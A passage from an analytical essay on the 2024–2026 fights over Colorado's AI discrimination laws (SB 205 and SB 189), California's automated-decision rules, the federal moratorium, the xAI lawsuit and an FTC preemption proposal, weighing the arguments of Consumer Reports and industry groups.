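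A temporary cure period is still defensible because the duties are new, the attorney general may not issue rules until the law takes effect, and a company can misread "materially influence" in good faith. Consumer Reports' position on cure periods is less clear than its position on the other issues. The coalition letter does not mention them, although its objection to broad defences would cover the defence in SB 205 for companies that discover and fix violations.

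From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought, how many cure periods it offered and how many companies failed to use them. These reports should show whether the right to cure works. But legislators will probably get only two, because the reporting duty is in the same subsection as the right to cure and expires with it.

An exclusive enforcer also needs staff. SB 189 gave Colorado's Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post. The department can also draw on its other consumer protection staff, but this funding is still hard to reconcile with Consumer Reports' August 2025 demand for either private lawsuits or well-funded state offices.

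Brookman made a similar point about the federal government in his May 2025 Senate testimony. He wrote that the FTC had the equivalent of 1,221 full-time employees for both consumer protection and competition, down from 1,746 in 1979, while the economy had grown nearly three times. Even when the FTC wins, it cannot get penalties for most violations of its main statute, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision often prevents it from recovering consumers' money. The 30% fall in staff supports his view that companies have too little reason to fear getting caught, although headcount is a crude measure of what an agency can do.

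California has a specialised agency that writes the rules and can hold hearings on violations. Consumer Reports defended and wanted to extend the agency's authority, so it evidently thought such a body could judge a company's assessment. Its doubts were about the capacity to enforce. The February 2025 comments attributed widespread non-compliance with privacy laws to the combination of minimal government enforcement and a lack of private enforcement. Brookman had argued for private enforcement of a privacy bill on similar grounds in 2019.

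### The business case against private suits and paperwork

Businesses have reasonable arguments against private suits. "Reasonable care" and "materially influence" have no settled meaning for hiring or lending software. A single enforcer can clarify these terms through rules before it sues anyone, while private claimants could bring the same question to many courts at once. An employer that rejects thousands of applicants might face thousands of claims over one faulty notice, and even weak claims cost money to defend. Letting district attorneys sue would partly address this objection by adding enforcers without giving every applicant a claim.

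Another objection to the paperwork is its cost. Lathrop GPM (2026) reported that businesses criticized SB 205 for its broad risk-management and assessment duties, and ArentFox Schiff mentioned the fear that these duties would stifle innovation. Most deployers buy their systems, so an annual assessment could require many companies to pay to describe the same product. SB 205 reduced this cost by letting one assessment cover several comparable systems and by accepting similar assessments written for other laws.

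Two of Consumer Reports' demands also conflict. A company that expects to publish its assessment, or to see it used in a lawsuit, has a reason to have lawyers write it and to leave out its doubts. Keeping assessments confidential might make them more candid, but the attorney general would then be the only outside reader. Requiring specific tests would ease this conflict, because a company has less room to be vague about a test result than about its "logic".

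Another worry is that a duty of care makes a company liable whenever something goes wrong. Brookman addressed this in his testimony, though he was discussing companies whose AI tools scammers misuse, not Colorado's act. He wrote that a duty to identify and remedy likely harms "does not amount to strict liability", which is liability however careful the company was. Under the FTC's test for unfair practices, a company has to take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent. His example was QChex, a service that let customers create cheques on any bank account without reasonably verifying that the account was theirs.

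The reasoning applies fairly well to SB 205, since "reasonable care" doesn't require a guaranteed result either. If anything, the case for a duty is stronger when an employer chooses the tool and uses it on applicants, because the harm doesn't depend on a scammer misusing it. But Brookman also said that the calculation is much harder for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, whose developers cannot cheaply anticipate every misuse. A developer of such a system could make the same point about its use in hiring.

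In his testimony, Brookman also asked Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and suggested financial rewards for reporting wrongdoing, arguing that AI systems are difficult for outsiders to test. He was not writing about impact assessments, but whistleblowers could help regulators learn what company documents omit. For example, an employee could tell the attorney general that a vendor had left a bad test result out of its documentation.

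## The disputes over delay, narrowing and repeal

Governor Polis made much of the case against SB 205 in the statement he issued when he signed it in May 2024. He worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation and competition, and he asked legislators to reconsider regulating the results of AI use regardless of intent. Debate over these points continued in Colorado for the next two years. There was a similar debate inside California's privacy agency, and from 2025 Republicans in Washington tried to take the decision away from the states.

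### The case against SB 205

When Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, its lawyers argued that SB 205 failed to define key terms. They called the law "unconstitutionally vague" and said it "invites arbitrary enforcement", according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026). Consumer Reports had also objected to an undefined term, "narrow procedural task", but it expected companies to exploit the vagueness, whereas xAI expected the attorney general to do so.

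Another complaint came from the Justice Department, which joined xAI's lawsuit and said SB 205's paperwork would "disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups". This is only partly convincing, because SB 205 spared many small companies that used these systems much of the paperwork, though a ten-person start-up that sold hiring software would have had the same documentation duties as a large vendor.

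Developers also objected to being responsible for the effects of their customers' use of a system. A developer often cannot see how an employer sets a cut-off score or which applicants it runs through the software. This was one of the hardest points to settle in the 2025 negotiations.

The US Chamber of Commerce gave some of the most specific examples of cost, though it was commenting on the October 2026 draft rules for SB 189. Those rules would require a company to name the sources of a person's data, down to the particular data broker, court or school, and would presume that the company knows where its vendors got their data. A company that does not hold the relevant data itself would have fifteen days to send the person a list of every third party that does. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, called the source requirement infeasible for companies with complex supply chains and asked that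 they be allowed to report categories of sources instead.

Someone whose file contains another person's eviction needs to know which broker supplied the record, or the same mistake may turn up in the next landlord's file. She could not tell from "public records" whom to contact. Tracing data back through several vendors could well be expensive, though. The Chamber also complained that Colorado had not published a quantitative estimate of compliance costs, and it is reasonable to ask for one before the duties begin.

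### How Consumer Reports answered

Consumer Reports at first treated the objections mostly as lobbying. In its statement on the signing of SB 205, Gedye said Colorado had "stood firm against pushback from tech industry lobbyists".

Consumer Reports published a more detailed reply in July 2025, a two-page brief titled *What You Need to Know About Colorado's AI Law*. The brief presented the demands of consumer, worker, housing and civil rights groups and named no author, so it is evidence of a coalition position, not of Brookman's personal view. On cost, it cited the law's exemptions for small businesses and for uses such as scientific research and fraud detection. It also noted that developers had to give their customers the information those customers needed to comply.

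The brief asked legislators to reject any delay. It argued that companies would have had nearly two years to prepare by February 2026, and that postponement would reward technology and venture capital groups that had "moved the goalposts" in negotiations. It also said all affected groups should have a say in any revision, and it asked for only narrow changes, such as clearer notices and wider testing.

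The point about preparation time is weaker than it looks, because Polis, the sponsors and the industry had agreed in 2024 to revise the law before it took effect. A company that built its compliance programme early risked building the wrong one. The brief itself proposed adding new testing duties about seven months before the start date.

The brief's arguments about enforcement are also in some tension. It listed the attorney general's exclusive authority and the defence for companies that fix their own violations as evidence that SB 205 was not burdensome. It then asked for either more money for the attorney general or a private right of action, which would have ended that exclusive authority.

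### Two bills in August 2025

After negotiations failed in the regular 2025 session, Polis called a special session for August. Industry groups backed HB 1008, and consumer advocates backed a rival bill, SB 4, which its supporters called the AI Sunshine Act.

The fullest account of the session is *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025), by Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, who supported SB 4. According to Oduro, HB 1008 would have delayed and ultimately weakened SB 205's protections. SB 4 would have kept protections against algorithmic discrimination while reducing what companies and state agencies had to do. It was already a concession by the advocates, who had accepted a lighter law in the hope of keeping its central purpose.

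SB 4 got strong support at its first hearing, but negotiations broke down over the weekend, especially on developers' responsibility for the effects of their systems. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and sponsor of both SB 205 and SB 4, told the Senate that it had become "impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone". He then proposed postponing SB 205 to 30 June 2026. Legislators stripped SB 4 down to that change, using the advocates' own bill for the delay that the July brief had asked them to reject.

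Oduro attributes the outcome to lobbying. Rodriguez said much the same at the May 2026 hearing on SB 189, where he blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending on AI policy (Woodruff, 2026, *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*). His view deserves weight because he took part in every round of negotiations, but he was also explaining why he was replacing his own law. Lobbying is probably not the whole explanation, because it was also hard to decide how to divide responsibility between a vendor and its customer. SB 189 later divided liability according to fault.

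### The working group and the divided advocates

In October 2025 Polis convened a new working group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended. Its members included technology companies, hospitals, school districts and consumer advocates, and its meetings were not fully public. In March 2026 the group released a draft almost identical to the bill that Rodriguez and other Democratic leaders introduced on 1 May.

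The main difference was the right to cure. The draft permanently gave companies up to ninety days to fix a violation. Rodriguez cut this to sixty days and had the provision expire in 2030, to avoid what he called an "eternal get-out-of-jail-free card". Bryan Leach, chief executive of the Denver shopping app Ibotta, told reporters that SB 189 was a marked improvement on the 2024 law but that he wanted legislators to reconsider the expiry. He thought a company should have a chance to fix a problem it might not know about.

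Rodriguez was unhappy with the result and told the committee that SB 189 was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements." He mentioned the Trump administration's different approach to AI as one of the circumstances he was responding to. The committee still approved the bill unanimously.

Several consumer and civil rights groups defended the bill. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who had served on the working group, said all sides had made concessions and warned legislators that changes could upset the balance. The ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project also testified in favour, according to the Colorado General Assembly's hearing record (2026). People for Responsible Technology, a coalition of unions and consumer groups that includes the ACLU of Colorado and the state AFL-CIO, told KUNC it was "cautiously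 optimistic".

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a national nonprofit, was more critical. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) emphasized that the bill removed "many important safety and testing requirements", exempted many industries likely to use the technology and left individuals unable to sue.

These groups may have disagreed less about what a good law would contain than about what was achievable. By the time of the hearing, the attorney general had agreed to hold off on enforcing SB 205, so voting down SB 189 would not have brought the old duties into force that June. However, the xAI lawsuit can't explain the terms of the compromise, because the working group published its draft in March and xAI sued on 9 April. It more likely discouraged anyone from holding out for better terms.

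Consumer Reports' July 2025 brief is weak evidence of whether the organisation would have supported SB 189. SB 189 lacks the bias analysis that Consumer Reports praised in the brief and the wider testing that it requested. But the brief dates from when SB 205 still had a start date and nobody had challenged it in court, and groups with similar aims accepted SB 189 after those conditions changed.

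### The argument over Colorado's draft rules

After SB 189 passed, the dispute moved to the attorney general's office. The October 2026 draft rules presume that software "materially influences" a decision if its output concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the decision was consistent with it. A company can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

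Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation. If a hiring manager watched a whole interview, decided against the applicant and only then saw the software's low score, the presumption would apply even though the score did not affect the decision. It would also apply more often to accurate software, because careful reviewers would agree with it more often. The Chamber also thought the rule would discourage companies from using human reviewers.

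The objection is logically sound, but the presumption mostly determines who has to produce evidence. The employer, unlike the applicant, knows what the manager read and in what order. The concern behind the rule also resembles the one about automation bias that Brookman and his colleagues raised in California. The Chamber prefers a test of whether the reviewer understands the subject, reviews relevant information independently and can reject the result. This is close to California's test for human involvement, so adopting it could exempt many of the scoring tools that SB 189 otherwise seems to cover.

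Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other industries had also raised potential conflicts with existing laws and the short time for implementation. On the other side, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but argued that companies could still use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. Consumer Reports did not join those comments. EPIC also sent a lawyer, Kara Williams, to testify at the hearing on 26 October.

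### California's agency and legislature

In California, business groups such as CalChamber pressed hardest for narrower rules. They thought the privacy agency was getting ahead of elected officials, while Consumer Reports maintained that the privacy statute required the agency to act. Governor Gavin Newsom also wrote to the agency in April 2025 to urge caution. The agency published its narrower draft the following month.

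CalChamber's argument would be stronger if elected officials had gone on to pass a law of their own. Three bills had failed or stalled by the end of 2025:

- **AB 2930** would have required companies to assess automated decision tools for discrimination and notify the people affected. It died at the end of the 2024 session without a final vote.
- **AB 1018** would have required developers to evaluate how their systems performed and given people notice and a chance to appeal. It passed the Assembly in 2025 and stalled in the Senate that September.
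- **SB 7** would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. It passed both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its restrictions and notice requirements were too broad.

This left the agency's rules as the main new regulation of automated decisions for most private companies in California, so narrowing them mattered more than it would have if there had also been a statute.

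### Brookman's case against a federal moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Brookman's most direct statement on the ban is his Senate testimony that month, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025). He argued that states had passed relatively few laws specifically regulating AI or automated decisions, despite talk of a contradictory patchwork. He said those laws generally targeted real harms, such as deepfake replicas of people and "blackbox" systems that unfairly deny people opportunities. He also objected that Congress was offering no federal protections to replace the ones it would remove.

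His first claim was fair when he made it, at least for automated decisions. Colorado's law had not taken effect and California's rules were not final. Virginia's governor had vetoed a bill that March, and Utah had narrowed its AI law, as Arnold & Porter recount. But "few so far" is a weak argument against a ten-year ban, because the ban's supporters were worried about future laws. Brookman noted in his testimony that twenty states had passed general privacy laws in six years, which shows how quickly state laws can multiply.

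Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that by late 2026 Connecticut had also passed a law on AI in employment, and that some of its duties began on 1 October, including a requirement that employers say in layoff notices whether AI was involved. California and Colorado offer a better test of the objection that state laws create a patchwork, because their rules start on the same day and cover many of the same decisions.

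As Zweifel-Keegan explains, both states cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado adds insurance and essential government services. California's rules apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal information of 100,000 people or households. Colorado's law has no minimum size and also covers nonprofits. The states also differ greatly in how much the software must contribute to a decision for the rules to apply.

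A national employer could write one notice as detailed as California requires and use it in both states. It could also treat every tool that counts in Colorado as if it counted in California. This would be simpler than keeping two systems, but it would give Californians rights that their state does not require. The differences between the two states' rules are therefore a burden, though probably a manageable one for a large company that already follows several state privacy laws. Smaller companies are more likely to be outside California's thresholds and so have fewer sets of rules to reconcile.

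Some of the differences between the two states also came from the campaign to narrow their rules. If California had adopted the broader test that Consumer Reports wanted and Colorado had kept its 2024 law, their thresholds would have been more similar.

The third part of Brookman's argument seems to me the strongest.

A national standard would solve the patchwork problem, whereas the moratorium would have made state laws uniform mainly by leaving people without protection. Brookman did not reject all preemption. In the same testimony, he criticized the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas, for exempting tool developers, especially given its broad preemption of state laws. He still thought the bill could be effective with targeted amendments.

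On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Polis had supported the moratorium, while forty state attorneys general, including Colorado's Phil Weiser, had opposed it.

### The executive order, the lawsuit and the FTC

The administration then tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and a National AI Legislative Framework followed in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California, Texas and Utah continued with their own rules.

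On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's case against SB 205. It was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that SB 205 violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact on groups defined by characteristics such as race and sex, and by exempting some forms of discrimination meant to advance diversity.

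The first argument restates Polis's earlier complaint about regulating results regardless of intent as a constitutional claim. It could apply well beyond AI, because federal employment law has long prohibited some practices that have an unjustified disparate impact. The second argument is narrower and depends on how a court would read one exemption in SB 205.

No court has decided either point. Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed the department to join and approved the pause in enforcement within hours. EPIC noted that SB 189 removed many of the provisions at issue, which could make some or all of the claims moot. The case was still pending in early October 2026, and enforcement was suspended.

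On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argued that if a state makes developers liable for discriminatory outputs, they may alter accurate outputs to avoid liability and so mislead their customers. This could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and federal law might then preempt the state law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the FTC used Colorado's 2024 act as an example even though the state had already repealed it. The FTC also wrote that SB 189 "poses many of the same concerns".

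That last claim is hard to reconcile with SB 189, which has no separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and mainly confirms that existing state discrimination law applies when companies use software. If that is enough pressure to conflict with Section 5, Colorado's ordinary discrimination law would seem to conflict with it too whenever an employer uses a scoring tool. The theory also depends on the original output being accurate, which was not true of the interview tools that journalists tested in 2021.

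The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to FTC Regarding Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal entirely, calling it a "legally unsupported" attempt to expand its powers. The comment period closed on 31 July. A policy statement would explain how the FTC reads the law, but a court would still have to decide whether Section 5 overrides Colorado's statute. In the meantime, Arnold & Porter advised companies to expect SB 189's duties to apply from 1 January 2027.
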